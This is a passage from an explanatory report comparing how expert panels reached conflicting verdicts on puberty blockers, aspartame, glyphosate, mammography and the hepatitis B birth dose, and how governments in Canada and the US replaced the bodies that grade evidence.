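This is a simplification, because benefits come in degrees and a careful assessment may identify patients who are more likely to benefit. But it shows how two panels could agree that, say, 60% would benefit and still give opposite advice. Nobody knows the actual percentage, so the advice depends even more on values. The Endocrine Society's stated priorities put it nearer the top of this table, while Sweden's health board, which concluded in 2022 that the risks probably outweigh the benefits for most minors, is nearer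 the bottom.

The bodies also differ on what doctors should do when they don't know whether a treatment works. The Cass Review treats blockers as a new treatment whose supporters have to show that it works before the NHS offers it widely. This is the usual rule for medicines, and it protects patients from treatments that doctors adopt in good faith and later regret. Supporters of access reply that the rule rests on the assumption that patients stay the same without the drug, when in fact their puberty continues.

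The Cass Review and the US medical societies also disagree about who should decide whether to take the risk. A doctor and a family can weigh the distress, health and wishes of one young person, who will live with the result. A national restriction protects families from a decision they may be poorly placed to make when in great distress, particularly if the doctor overstates the evidence. But it also harms young people who would have benefited from treatment and had no say in the policy. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody records who they are, whereas a patient who regrets treatment can name the clinic that provided it.

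Under GRADE, a panel can make a conditional recommendation on low-certainty evidence, or recommend a treatment only within research when better studies could resolve important doubts. The Endocrine Society's suggestion to offer blockers and Cass's advice to restrict them to research are therefore both acceptable uses of the evidence. Supporters and opponents of blockers go beyond the evidence when they tell families that the drugs are proven to relieve distress or proven to do more harm than good.

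### Australia, Europe and a trial on hold

Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), the government's medical research agency, is a clear example of the first approach. On 16 November 2026 it published draft advice, based on GRADE and a new systematic review, with a conditional recommendation in favour of blockers. Under the draft, doctors can consider blockers for someone under 18 who has started puberty, has gender incongruence and wants the treatment, if clinicians assess it as suitable and the young person, parents and doctors decide together.

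Unlike the Endocrine Society, the draft does not require the young person to be in distress, so that care can start before distress develops. But the evidence comes mostly from adolescents with dysphoria, so it is even less direct for those without it.

The agency says low certainty means that the precise size of some benefits or harms is uncertain. This is too reassuring, because where certainty is very low there may be no benefit at all. The agency is right that a panel can still give useful advice on such evidence.

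In *Landmark review backs puberty blockers for Australian youth*, Wisbey (2026) quotes the draft's warning that a decision to "wait and see" may not improve distress and can affect a young person's health. She also reports that the advice does not bind the states and territories, which run public gender services. Queensland had paused hormone treatment for new patients under 18 almost two years earlier, and the Northern Territory announced in December 2025 that it would stop funding blockers and hormones for children. Public consultation on the draft runs until 18 January 2027, and the full guideline, which will also cover hormones, should follow in 2028.

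Other countries have split along similar lines:

| Body | Position on blockers |
|---|---|
| Finland's health services council, 2020 | Psychological support first, blockers case by case |
| Sweden's health board, 2022 | Research or exceptional cases |
| NHS England, 2024 | Research only |
| Medical societies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, 2025 | An option after individual assessment |
| NHMRC, draft of 2026 | Conditional recommendation in favour |

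In South Africa, the *Rapid review of gender-affirming healthcare for children and adolescents* assessed much of the newer evidence favourably. It drew on about 100 primary studies of blockers and hormones from 2021 to 2025, and found that the drugs generally have their intended physical effects and that side effects are mostly mild and manageable. The first finding is consistent with York's reviews. The second matters to families, but does not show whether patients end up happier than they would have been without the drugs. Another systematic review of blockers appeared in *JAMA Pediatrics* in September 2026. *Irreversible Damage?* (2026), published by the American trans news site Assigned Media, presented that review as an answer to claims that the drugs cause permanent damage.

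In March 2026, NHS England published ten new evidence reviews on hormones, each on a narrow question. For oestrogen taken without other hormone treatment, NHS England (2026) screened 1,233 references, read 69 papers in full and included four. York had earlier found 53 eligible studies on hormones. The *Open letter to NHS Director for Specialised Services*, written by opponents of what its title calls a hormone ban, objects that the ten reviews together found only 11 and that six found none.

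The narrow questions address a real problem, since the York team had found it hard to separate the effects of hormones from those of earlier treatment with blockers. But they also exclude the usual course of treatment. A large American study published in 2023 did not qualify. It followed 315 young people for two years after they started hormones and found modest average improvements in depression, anxiety and life satisfaction. It had no comparison group, so including it would not have produced high certainty. But a reader who learns that six reviews found nothing could easily conclude that nobody has studied these patients.

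PATHWAYS, a trial led by King's College London, was supposed to provide better evidence on blockers. The investigators planned to recruit about 226 young people and randomly assign them to start blockers immediately or a year later. This design partly addresses the ethical objection to trials, because everyone who remains eligible can eventually have the drug. But a one-year comparison cannot settle how blockers affect bones, fertility or regret in adulthood. In February 2026 the government paused preparations after the medicines regulator raised new safety concerns and proposed a minimum age of 14. That limit would exclude many of the patients for whom blockers were designed, because most are well into puberty by then. While no trial is recruiting, young people in England who are told that blockers are available only in research cannot get them at all.

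## Aspartame and glyphosate: cancer verdicts from different agencies

The bodies that disagree about puberty blockers mostly accept the same account of the studies and differ over what to do. Agencies that assess chemicals often publish a finding without recommending anything, but their verdicts can also conflict. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which is part of WHO, published a more worrying verdict than other agencies on the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015 and on the sweetener aspartame in 2023. The aspartame verdicts differ because IARC assessed hazard while the others assessed risk. People often explain the glyphosate conflict the same way, but that explanation is wrong.

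### Aspartame and the daily limit

On 14 July 2023, IARC classed aspartame as possibly carcinogenic to humans. The same day JECFA, a joint committee of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that assesses food additives, kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 mg per kilogram of body weight. They announced both results in one press release, IARC's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023).

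IARC sorts substances, jobs and habits into four groups:

| Group | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Tobacco smoke, alcohol, processed meat |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Red meat, night shift work, glyphosate |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Aspartame, aloe vera whole leaf extract |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Coffee |

IARC's groups are based on the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not on how much cancer it causes. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in Group 1 because the evidence is convincing for both, although smoking kills far more people. IARC put aspartame in Group 2B on "limited" evidence in humans, which means that researchers have found a link that could be causal but can't confidently rule out chance, bias or some other cause. The link was with liver cancer, in a few studies of people who drank artificially sweetened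 drinks.

IARC assesses hazard (whether something can cause harm at all), while JECFA assesses risk (how likely harm is at real exposures). Food Safety Magazine's *JECFA Concludes Safety of 15 Food Flavorings, Aspartame* lists the four steps in JECFA's assessment: identifying the hazards, working out how the harm varies with dose, estimating how much people consume, and combining the results.

An acceptable daily intake is the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. Toxicologists usually take the highest dose that did no harm in long animal studies and divide it by 100, to allow for differences between animals and people and among people. For aspartame that dose was 4,000 mg per kilogram, which gives 40. For an adult of 70 kg:

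40 mg × 70 = 2,800 mg a day

A can of diet drink contains roughly 200 to 300 mg of aspartame. Assuming none from other food, the adult would reach the limit at just over 9 cans a day if each contains 300 mg, or 14 if each contains 200 mg. A 20 kg child would reach it at three or four cans.

Both verdicts can therefore be true, because there may be slight reason to suspect that aspartame can cause cancer but no appreciable danger in the amounts people drink. The two assessments are also close where they overlap, on whether aspartame is a hazard at all. JECFA found the evidence of a link with cancer in humans unconvincing, which is hard to distinguish from IARC's "limited".

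The reconciliation depends on the assumption that aspartame doesn't cause cancer by damaging DNA. Toxicologists generally assume that a chemical that does may have no safe dose, so a daily limit wouldn't make sense for it. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union, looked at this again in 2026. EFSA's plain-language summary, *PLS*, reports no concern about damage to genetic material and no support for a causal link between cancer and the amounts people now consume.

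The campaign group foodwatch (2025) had complained to EFSA that the agency's last full evaluation dated from 2013 and that independent studies suggesting harm had accumulated since. The new assessment covered literature up to June 2025 and reconfirmed the limit of 40 mg. EFSA estimates that people in every age group consume less than that.

### Glyphosate and the word "hazard"

In March 2015, 17 experts meeting at IARC classed glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. They found limited evidence that it causes cancer in humans, mainly non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells. They found sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in rodents and strong evidence that it can damage DNA. That November, EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in humans.

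IARC and EFSA both judged whether glyphosate can cause cancer, which is a question of hazard. EFSA wrote in its announcement, *Glyphosate*, that the chemical was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. According to GreenFacts, EFSA added that the evidence did not support classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen under the EU's chemicals regulation, which sorts chemicals by what they can do, much as IARC does. Yet a Lincoln Daily News story told consumers that the key distinction was between hazard and risk, and reported specialists' view that both agencies were probably right in their own contexts.

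Sweden was the only EU member state whose experts disagreed with EFSA's conclusion on human cancer. Sten Flodström, an adviser to the Swedish Chemicals Agency who sat on the panel, applied the same EU criteria as his colleagues but read the evidence differently. He said in BakeryandSnacks' *Glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer, says EFSA* (2015) that glyphosate met the criteria well enough to count as possibly carcinogenic, and in his opinion probably.

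In 2016, a joint WHO and Food and Agriculture Organization panel on pesticide residues assessed the risk from glyphosate. The panel could not rule out that glyphosate causes cancer in mice at very high doses, but thought it unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet. This is compatible with IARC's verdict on glyphosate, just as JECFA's verdict on aspartame is compatible with IARC's.

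### Secret studies and commercial weedkillers

EFSA attributed much of the difference to studies that IARC had not assessed. Companies that want a pesticide approved must test it and submit the results, and regulators review these studies even when they are unpublished. IARC uses only publicly available evidence, which includes some company studies that regulators have described in public documents.

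The case for admitting company studies is that they follow standard protocols, which limits researchers' freedom to pick a method that suits the result, and that regulators can ask for data on individual animals. Leaving the studies out also discards much of the animal evidence. The argument for IARC's rule is that it excludes studies outsiders can't read and therefore can't check, which matters because the company that paid for a study profits if the result is reassuring.

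The history of one influential paper strengthens the case for openness. In 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review concluding that the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In emails later released through a lawsuit, an employee of Monsanto, Roundup's manufacturer, described the company doing the writing while outside scientists would "edit & sign their names". The journal retracted the review in November 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). The journal's editor also objected that the review had relied on unpublished Monsanto studies of cancer when other studies existed. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replied that the acknowledgements had properly described Monsanto's role.

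Sixty-six scientists, several of them from chemical companies and consultancies, want the retraction reversed. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue that the editor identified no scientific error, and that regulators who later saw all the studies reached the same conclusion. They are right that the retraction doesn't show that glyphosate is dangerous. Agencies assess the original studies, so losing one review takes little away from their evidence. But they defend the omission of other companies' studies by saying that these were confidential and Monsanto had no access to them. If even the manufacturer could not read all the evidence, an independent toxicologist had little chance of checking it.

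The agencies also assessed somewhat different substances. Commercial weedkillers contain other ingredients, including surfactants, which help them kill plants, according to the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS). EFSA assessed glyphosate alone, because under EU law the member states assess each product separately. IARC also considered commercial products, which are what farmers spray.

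This difference explains only part of the disagreement. Both verdicts could be true if only the other ingredients caused cancer, but IARC found sufficient evidence that glyphosate itself causes cancer in animals.

### How to count tumours in mice

The agencies also disagreed about studies they had both read. In a typical cancer test, researchers give groups of rodents different doses for most of their lives and then count tumours. Here is an invented result, with 50 mice in each group and doses that rise in equal steps:

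| Dose | None | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice with a tumour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A pairwise test compares one dosed group with the undosed group. If the chemical had no effect, all four of these tumours would still occur in the high-dose group by chance about 6% of the time. That is above the usual 5% cut-off, so the result is not statistically significant. A trend test uses all four groups to check whether tumours increase with dose. A rise this steep would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so by this test the result is significant.

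According to EFSA (2015), IARC found significant upward trends in two mouse studies in which the European reviewers saw no significant effect. IARC also took two rat studies as showing significant effects. There is a good statistical argument for IARC's approach, because a trend test uses more of the data and is better at detecting an effect that grows with dose.

EFSA's best reply is that testing for many tumours will produce some significant results by chance. Researchers examine dozens of tumour types in both sexes, and 40 independent comparisons of a harmless chemical would produce about two such results. In a reply to an open letter from critics of its verdict, EFSA (2017) noted that the letter's table of tumours listed only the significant results, so readers couldn't tell how many comparisons were not significant. This objection is weaker if the same tumour keeps appearing in separate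 studies.

EFSA also discounted tumours at high doses because these doses may have made the animals generally ill. That concern is reasonable, but researchers use high doses because a weak carcinogen might otherwise go undetected. A group of 50 mice is too small to reveal a risk of 1 in 1,000. Someone asking only whether glyphosate can cause cancer should therefore be slower to discount those results than someone setting a limit for food.

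The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which recommends how the EU should classify chemicals, agreed with EFSA in 2017 and again in 2022. ECHA (2022) defended its committee, saying that its members were experts in applying the EU criteria and had weighed all the evidence. A spokesperson told the campaign site GMWatch that the tumour findings "were not dismissed", but that ECHA had not established that glyphosate caused the tumours.

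### Studies of people who spray

Most of the human studies available in 2015 asked people with and without lymphoma about their past pesticide use. Patients looking for a cause may remember exposures that healthy people forget, which can create a false link. Studies that record exposure before anyone falls ill avoid this problem. The largest of them, the Agricultural Health Study of American farmers and other pesticide users, has found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

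IARC and EFSA differed little on the human evidence. IARC called it limited, which falls short of concluding that glyphosate causes lymphoma, and nearly all of EFSA's experts found no evidence of causation. The agencies disagreed most sharply about the rodent tumours. IARC judged the animal evidence sufficient, and under its rules, sufficient evidence in animals and limited evidence in humans normally make a substance "probably carcinogenic". The European reviewers rejected the animal evidence, so they had none to combine with the human evidence.

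### New rats, new reviews and two court decisions

In 2025 the Ramazzini Institute in Italy published a rat study of glyphosate. EHN's *New study links common weed killer glyphosate to several cancers* describes how researchers exposed more than 1,000 rats to glyphosate or commercial weedkillers through drinking water, starting before birth. The researchers reported more tumours even at the lowest dose, 0.5 mg per kilogram, which is the EU's acceptable daily intake. The study addressed two old complaints by making its results public and testing both the pure chemical and commercial products.

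The German risk assessment institute, BfR, replied that the study's design made it hard to compare with earlier ones. It wanted the raw data and a proper comparison with tumour rates in untreated rats from other experiments, since a few tumours of a type that often arises naturally mean little. The European Commission asked both ECHA and EFSA to examine the study. Food Safety Magazine reports that ECHA's committee again concluded on 8 September 2026 that glyphosate does not warrant classification as a carcinogen. Glyphosate's EU approval runs until December 2033.

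In the United States, NIEHS published three papers on 20 November 2026 that review the animal and human evidence. The health department had requested the work in late 2025. NIEHS's *Protocol Development* explains that the team originally planned to reach a formal conclusion about the level of evidence, then dropped that step. Commentators filled the gap with their own conclusions:

- Gillam (2026), in *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer*, emphasises the "positive association" that the review of human studies found with cancers of the blood and lymph system.
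- Barolini (2026), in *Glifosato, un istituto federale degli Stati Uniti ne conferma la cancerogenicità*, tells Italian readers in the headline that the institute has confirmed glyphosate causes cancer.
- Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, points out that the two human studies NIEHS rated highest found no link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and that the increases in the 2025 rat study were inconsistent and mostly at 50 mg per kilogram, a hundred times the EU limit.

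The NIEHS papers conclude that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", that the effects were generally small and not always replicated, and that chance remains a reasonable explanation for the human results. Barolini's headline is therefore wrong. But Health Nerd also overstates how well the reviews match the European agencies by claiming that they basically agree, because "may be a human carcinogen" is a different conclusion from "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard". NIEHS's assessment of the human studies is closest to what IARC calls limited evidence.

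The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is also reassessing glyphosate, which it has long held is not likely to cause cancer. In August, the agency expected to finish by the end of the year (EPA, 2026), but *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026) gives early 2027. A spokesman said the agency will not rely on the retracted review (The New Lede, *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025).

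Two court decisions in 2026 add nothing to the evidence, because neither court decided whether glyphosate causes cancer. The Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto in June (Parker, 2026, *Monsanto SCOTUS Win Ignites MAHA Revolt Over Glyphosate*). On the day NIEHS published its reviews, a Missouri judge approved a $7.25 billion settlement of claims over Roundup, but companies settle lawsuits for many reasons.

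### Writing out the questions

When two bodies reach opposite verdicts, a reader can write out the exact question each one answered, including the substance, the dose and the standard of proof, and then check whether both answers could be true.

| Body | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| IARC, aspartame | How strong is the evidence that it can cause cancer at any dose? | Limited, so "possibly" |
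| JECFA, aspartame | How much can people consume daily without appreciable risk? | Up to 40 mg per kg |
| IARC, glyphosate | How strong is the evidence that it can cause cancer, alone or in products? | Strong enough for "probably" |
| EFSA, glyphosate | Does the evidence on glyphosate alone meet the EU criteria for a carcinogen? | No |
| Residues panel, glyphosate | Is it likely to cause cancer through food? | Unlikely |

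The two verdicts on aspartame are easy to reconcile. IARC's verdict on glyphosate is also compatible with the residues panel's, but it conflicts with EFSA's even after allowing for the different products and criteria, because the two agencies drew opposite conclusions from some of the same mouse and rat data. Checking for differences in what is being compared also helps with vaping, which one side usually compares with smoking and the other with breathing clean air.

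The table should also include the reader's question. Someone worried about traces of glyphosate in bread can take some comfort from the residues panel's verdict, whichever agency is right about the hazard. But that verdict concerns food, so it can't reassure a groundskeeper who has sprayed Roundup for 20 years and has had much higher exposure. His question depends on the evidence about hazard and the studies of people who spray, which the agencies still disagree about.

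## Governments that replace the bodies that grade evidence

In 2024, the Canadian and American task forces disagreed about mammograms. Canada's government has since suspended and then closed its task force, and the American health secretary has dismissed the leaders of his and chosen half of its present members. Removing a panel's members doesn't make its earlier verdicts wrong, but readers trust a grading body because of how its members work, and a government can change that without changing the body's name.

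### Canada suspends its task force

The Canadian task force published its draft advice on breast screening in late May 2024. The Canadian Cancer Society and other experts wanted screening to start at 40, and Mark Holland, then health minister, criticised the draft within days. That October the Public Health Agency of Canada, which funds the task force, set up an outside review chaired by Vivek Goel. The reviewers' job was to study the task force's governance, mandate and scientific processes, not to reassess the mammography trials.

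Holland acted before the reviewers reported. On 4 March 2025 the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care (2025) announced that he had told it to stop work. It was close to submitting five guidelines, on breast cancer, cervical cancer, quitting smoking, and depression in adults and in young people. Its chair, Guylène Thériault, said the members welcomed the reviewers' forthcoming recommendations but were surprised by the minister's announcement.

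The reviewers reported in June 2025. They wanted a clear mandate and "living guidelines", which a panel revises as research appears instead of every few years (Ritchie, 2025, *Health screening task force to re-launch next spring*). They also proposed making the task force an external advisory body with more transparent governance (Town and Country Today, *Health screening task force to relaunch next spring*). The old task force welcomed the report and offered to help carry out its recommendations.

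The government let the old panel publish two guidelines it had already submitted, on smoking and on adult depression. Health Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, states that the panel would not complete its breast cancer guideline. The 2024 advice against routine mammograms for women in their forties therefore remained a draft. rdnewsNOW's *Canada launches new preventive health advisory committee after disbanding task force* (2026) reports that in June 2026, two months later than planned, the government launched a new advisory committee to replace the panel.

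Critics had complained long before 2024 that cancer specialists could advise the old task force but not vote, and that it updated its guidelines too slowly. Dense Breasts Canada, a patient group, had campaigned for reform for eight years (*DBC welcomes the federal government’s commitment to modernizing the Canadian Task Force*). The Canadian Cancer Society's *Expert report an impressive first step* (2025) lists closer work with cancer experts among the changes the charity had requested.

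The task force defended itself by saying that its volunteers had no stake in the answer, whereas radiologists, for example, earn money from mammograms. The complaint about speed is fair in general, but faster updates would have added little trial evidence on women in their forties, because nobody has run a new trial comparing screening with no screening.

Under the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Draft Implementation Plan for the Renewed Canadian Task Force*, specialists and at least two patients would join the working group for each guideline and vote on every important decision. Anyone with a financial conflict of interest would be excluded, and the agency would publish members' disclosures. The task force would still approve the final recommendations. This is a reasonable compromise because it gives specialists a say while excluding those who would profit from the result.

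The working groups will also vote on decision thresholds. A group with more cancer specialists might well choose a lower threshold for breast cancer deaths than the old panel did, and could then recommend mammograms from age 40 based on the same trials. That would be legitimate, because the threshold is a value judgement, but it would not show that the old panel had misread the evidence.

The suspension is harder to defend. In its note, Health Canada tells the minister to stress the "arms-length nature of guideline development", so that Canadians can trust that the government has not influenced the advice. Yet a minister had suspended the panel after criticising its draft, and under the new plan members serve at the discretion of a vice president of the agency. Holland may have cared only about the process, which did have real problems, but future members will still know that the last panel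 was suspended after it published an unpopular draft.

### New members for the US task force

In the United States, the change began with a lawsuit by employers who objected to providing insurance that covers HIV-prevention drugs. They argued that the US Preventive Services Task Force had too much power for a panel whose members the Senate had not confirmed. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Kennedy v. Braidwood* in June 2025, because the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., can remove members at will and review their recommendations before they bind insurers. By confirming his control of the panel, the ruling preserved free coverage of services graded A or B, as many medical groups had hoped.

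Kennedy's department cancelled the task force's next meeting, in July 2025. A government shutdown prevented the November meeting, and the department postponed another in March 2026, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026). In May Kennedy dismissed the task force's leaders, John Wong and Esa Davis. In September he appointed eight new members to the 16-member task force, including two heart specialists, a radiologist, a gastroenterologist, a children's cancer specialist and an expert in health finance.

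Kennedy had told a Senate committee in April that the task force was "lackadaisical and negligent". Kovac (2026) reports in *RFK, Jr. is turning his attention to another vital health advisory group* that Kennedy wanted more members from specialties he considered underrepresented, such as oncology and anaesthesiology. The American Medical Association asked him to restore the old selection process, which favoured experts in primary care and prevention. Adam Carroll, president of AcademyHealth, an organisation for health services researchers, warned that the new panel might make insurers pay for screening that does more harm than good.

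There is a respectable case for Kennedy's authority, because someone accountable to voters should be able to replace a panel's members when its grades decide what insurers must cover. The case for adding specialists is much the same as in Canada. But the charge of negligence is a weak reason for the changes since 2025, because a panel can't update its advice while the department keeps cancelling its meetings.

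The task force's old panel gave mammograms from age 40 a B grade in April 2024, before any of these changes. That grade still appears to stand, so doctors who cite the task force on mammograms today are citing the old panel's advice. The task force did not meet to consider recommendations between March 2025 and 19 November 2026, and the three it considered that day were on cervical cancer, alcohol and depression around childbirth.

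### Two schedules for childhood vaccines

Kennedy went further with the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which has advised the federal government on vaccines for more than 60 years. In June 2025 he dismissed all its members, saying this was necessary to restore public trust, and appointed replacements. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) and other medical groups sued the following month. According to YubaNet, the groups later complained that the new members lacked the necessary credentials and experience.

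In September, the new committee postponed a vote on the hepatitis B vaccine that American babies receive at birth (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*). In December, it voted that if the mother had tested negative for the virus, parents and doctors should decide whether to give the birth dose.

On 5 January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which publishes the federal schedule, went beyond the committee's advice and stopped recommending six vaccines for all children, cutting the number of routine vaccines from 17 to 11. The agency did not consult ACIP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule*. The six vaccines protect against hepatitis A and B, influenza, rotavirus, respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) and meningococcal disease, according to Fierce Pharma's *Judge pumps brakes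 on RFK Jr.'s vaccine overhaul*. The CDC still recommends them for children in some risk groups, and other families can decide with a doctor.

The AAP publishes its own schedule, which keeps the routine recommendations that the CDC dropped. For the first time in decades, American parents have two national schedules that differ on several vaccines.

### The hepatitis B dose at birth

Supporters of dropping the universal hepatitis B birth dose argued that the mother's test can show whether a baby needs the vaccine at birth, because a baby whose mother doesn't carry the virus is very unlikely to catch it in the first weeks of life. Denmark and several other rich countries with few infections give the vaccine at birth only to babies of infected mothers. Supporters also argued that trials of the birth dose had followed too few babies for too short a time to rule out rare or delayed harms.

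The paediatricians argue that testing mothers doesn't protect every baby. Some women are never tested, some catch the virus after the test, and clerks occasionally record a result wrongly. Babies can also catch the virus from other people at home. About 90% of infected newborns develop a lifelong infection, which can lead to cirrhosis or liver cancer. The United States began recommending the vaccine for all infants in 1991, and infections among children and teenagers have since fallen steeply. Doctors have given the birth dose to tens of millions of babies without finding a serious safety problem beyond rare allergic reactions.

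The fall in infections doesn't show how much the birth dose adds, because later doses prevent infections too. The paediatricians have the stronger argument on safety. Small trials can't exclude a rare harm, but decades of monitoring would probably have revealed one large enough to outweigh the benefit.

The comparison with Denmark is the best argument for the change, but it depends on whether American hospitals find infected mothers as reliably as Danish ones do. Anders Hviid, of Denmark's public health institute, objected when the American government used his country as a model, saying "Public health is not one size fits all" (Truthout, *Judge Blocks CDC Childhood Vaccine Changes Made by RFK Jr. Panel Picks*).

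Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to regard a very small risk. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 1 in 50,000 babies would catch the virus if only babies whose mothers had tested positive got the birth dose. A family could reasonably ignore a risk that low. Across about 3.6 million births a year, it would mean 72 infected babies, about 65 of whom would stay infected for life. A panel that thinks about one family at a time can therefore reach a different verdict from one that thinks about the whole country. If the vaccine is as safe as it appears, the benefit also comes with very little risk, which favours keeping the dose.

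Nearly all of this evidence was available before 2025. The committee's members had changed, and so had the importance they gave to foreign practice and parental choice.

### The courts step in

On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy, of the federal court in Massachusetts, blocked the changes while the lawsuit continues. He suspended the appointments of 13 committee members, their votes and the January schedule, returning the federal schedule to its May 2025 version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*. His order also reversed the December vote on hepatitis B, according to *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026) by the American College of Physicians, one of the groups that sued.

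| Date | Federal advice on hepatitis B vaccine at birth | AAP's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2025 | All newborns | All newborns |
| December 2025 | Individual decision if the mother tests negative | All newborns |
| January 2026 | Risk groups or individual decision | All newborns |
| From 16 March 2026 | All newborns, under the court's order | All newborns |

An AI system that deferred to current federal advice would have changed its answer in December and changed it back in March, though no new study of the vaccine came out in between.

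Murphy found that Kennedy had probably broken the law on how agencies choose advisory committees, and that the CDC had skipped steps in changing the schedule. He did not decide whether babies need the vaccine at birth, so a higher court could overturn his order without deciding whether the January schedule was medically sound.

The government appealed in April. In June its lawyers complained in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". Their complaint has some merit, since ACIP has too few members to meet and so can't advise on new vaccines either. Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy used to lead, tried to join the case. In *Appellants’ Emergency Motion Under FRAP 8 (a)(2)(A)(ii), for Relief Pending Appeal* (Children's Health Defense,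 2026), the group and its co-appellants asked the appeals court to rule within 21 days so that the Supreme Court could still review the matter before its term ended in late June.

President Trump also acted directly on 29 May, when he ordered the CDC to align its schedule with an assessment that called for fewer childhood vaccines, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*. In August he signed another order, which itself recommends fewer vaccines for most children and urges parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. A president who recommends a schedule by executive order is not a grading body, even if the order cites studies.

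The appeals court heard the case in Boston on 6 October. Zorn asked the judges to lift the block so that Kennedy could rebuild the committee (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The judges seemed unsure about the order's legal basis, and one judge could not tell what authority Murphy had relied on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. A group of states is pursuing a separate challenge in California.

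Murphy's order was still in force at the time of the October hearing, so the federal schedule recommended some vaccines for all children against the wishes of the president and his health secretary. The schedule agreed with the paediatricians on hepatitis B, but only because a judge had restored it.

### What outsiders can check

Readers can't observe a panel's deliberations, but they can look for signs that its process has changed. Several appeared at the American task force's meeting of 19 and 20 November 2026, its first with the new members. The fullest account of the meeting is AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026). AcademyHealth's president is a critic of Kennedy's plans, but the account also includes praise for the new panel.

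If the task force later grades any of the services discussed at its meeting, a reader can start by checking whether it commissioned a systematic review before doing so. On the first day, researchers from Kaiser Permanente presented a systematic review of lifestyle counselling to prevent heart disease. They admitted the effects were small, and the members questioned them closely, much as the old panel would have. On the second day, three experts chosen by government staff argued for more screening, with no review of the evidence to support them. All three disclosed advisory work for drug companies. Several members had objected to the format beforehand. The health department says the talks do not influence the panel's topics or conclusions.

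They can also compare the text the panel approved with the text the government publishes. Some members told the Washington Post that health officials had edited the cervical cancer recommendation, including by removing references to race and ethnicity. The staff called the changes editorial, but members disagreed. The public can't tell whether the edits altered the advice unless both versions are published.

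Financial interests are also worth checking. All 16 task force members now serve under conflict-of-interest waivers, whereas the government used to ask candidates to sell investments that created a conflict. The agency that supports the task force says it will post members' non-financial conflicts but keep the financial ones confidential. Canada's draft plan is stricter on both points. Specialists often have financial conflicts, so a government that appoints more of them needs to disclose more. The same standard should apply to medical societies, including the AAP, which Kennedy has criticised for accepting donations from vaccine makers.

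Published methods matter too, because the meaning of a grade can change. The American task force has so far kept cost out of its grades, but some members proposed a working group on cost-effectiveness. If the task force began to count cost, a B in 2027 would not mean the same as the B it gave mammograms in 2024.

A verdict that changes when the evidence has not is the hardest sign to interpret. The old American task force raised its grade for mammograms in women in their forties from a C to a B without any new trial against no screening. Nobody had replaced its members to get that result, and it published its reasons, so critics could test them. The CDC's January schedule changed six recommendations at once without going to the committee that normally reviews them, and skipping that review is a much better reason for suspicion than a changed verdict alone.

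A government's involvement does not by itself discredit a document. The president ordered the US health department's report on gender treatment for minors, but the report had a methods appendix that outsiders could examine. The panel that wrote the Canadian draft on mammograms no longer exists, but the draft still has its evidence review, thresholds and tables. Anyone can compare those with whatever the new committee publishes and see whether the committee found new studies or chose a different threshold.

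## What caused each disagreement

A new panel can reverse its predecessor's advice without any new study, but in most disagreements neither panel has replaced the other. The table shows how much each difference between panels contributed to the disagreement in six pairs of verdicts. "Major" means the verdicts would probably have been much closer without that difference, and "minor" means it contributed. A dash means any difference had little effect.

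| Split | Question asked | Studies admitted | Quality ratings | Decision threshold | Weighing of harms | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms at 40–49: US and Canadian task forces | – | Major | Minor | Minor | Major | – |
| E-cigarettes: PHE and WHO | Major | Minor | – (neither graded) | – | Major | Minor |
| Puberty blockers: Cass Review and Endocrine Society | – | – | – | – | Major | Minor |
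| Aspartame: IARC and JECFA | Major | – | – | – | – | Major |
| Glyphosate: IARC and EFSA | Minor | Major | Major | – | – | Minor |
| Hepatitis B vaccine at birth: ACIP (December 2025) and AAP | – | – | Minor | Major | Minor | – |

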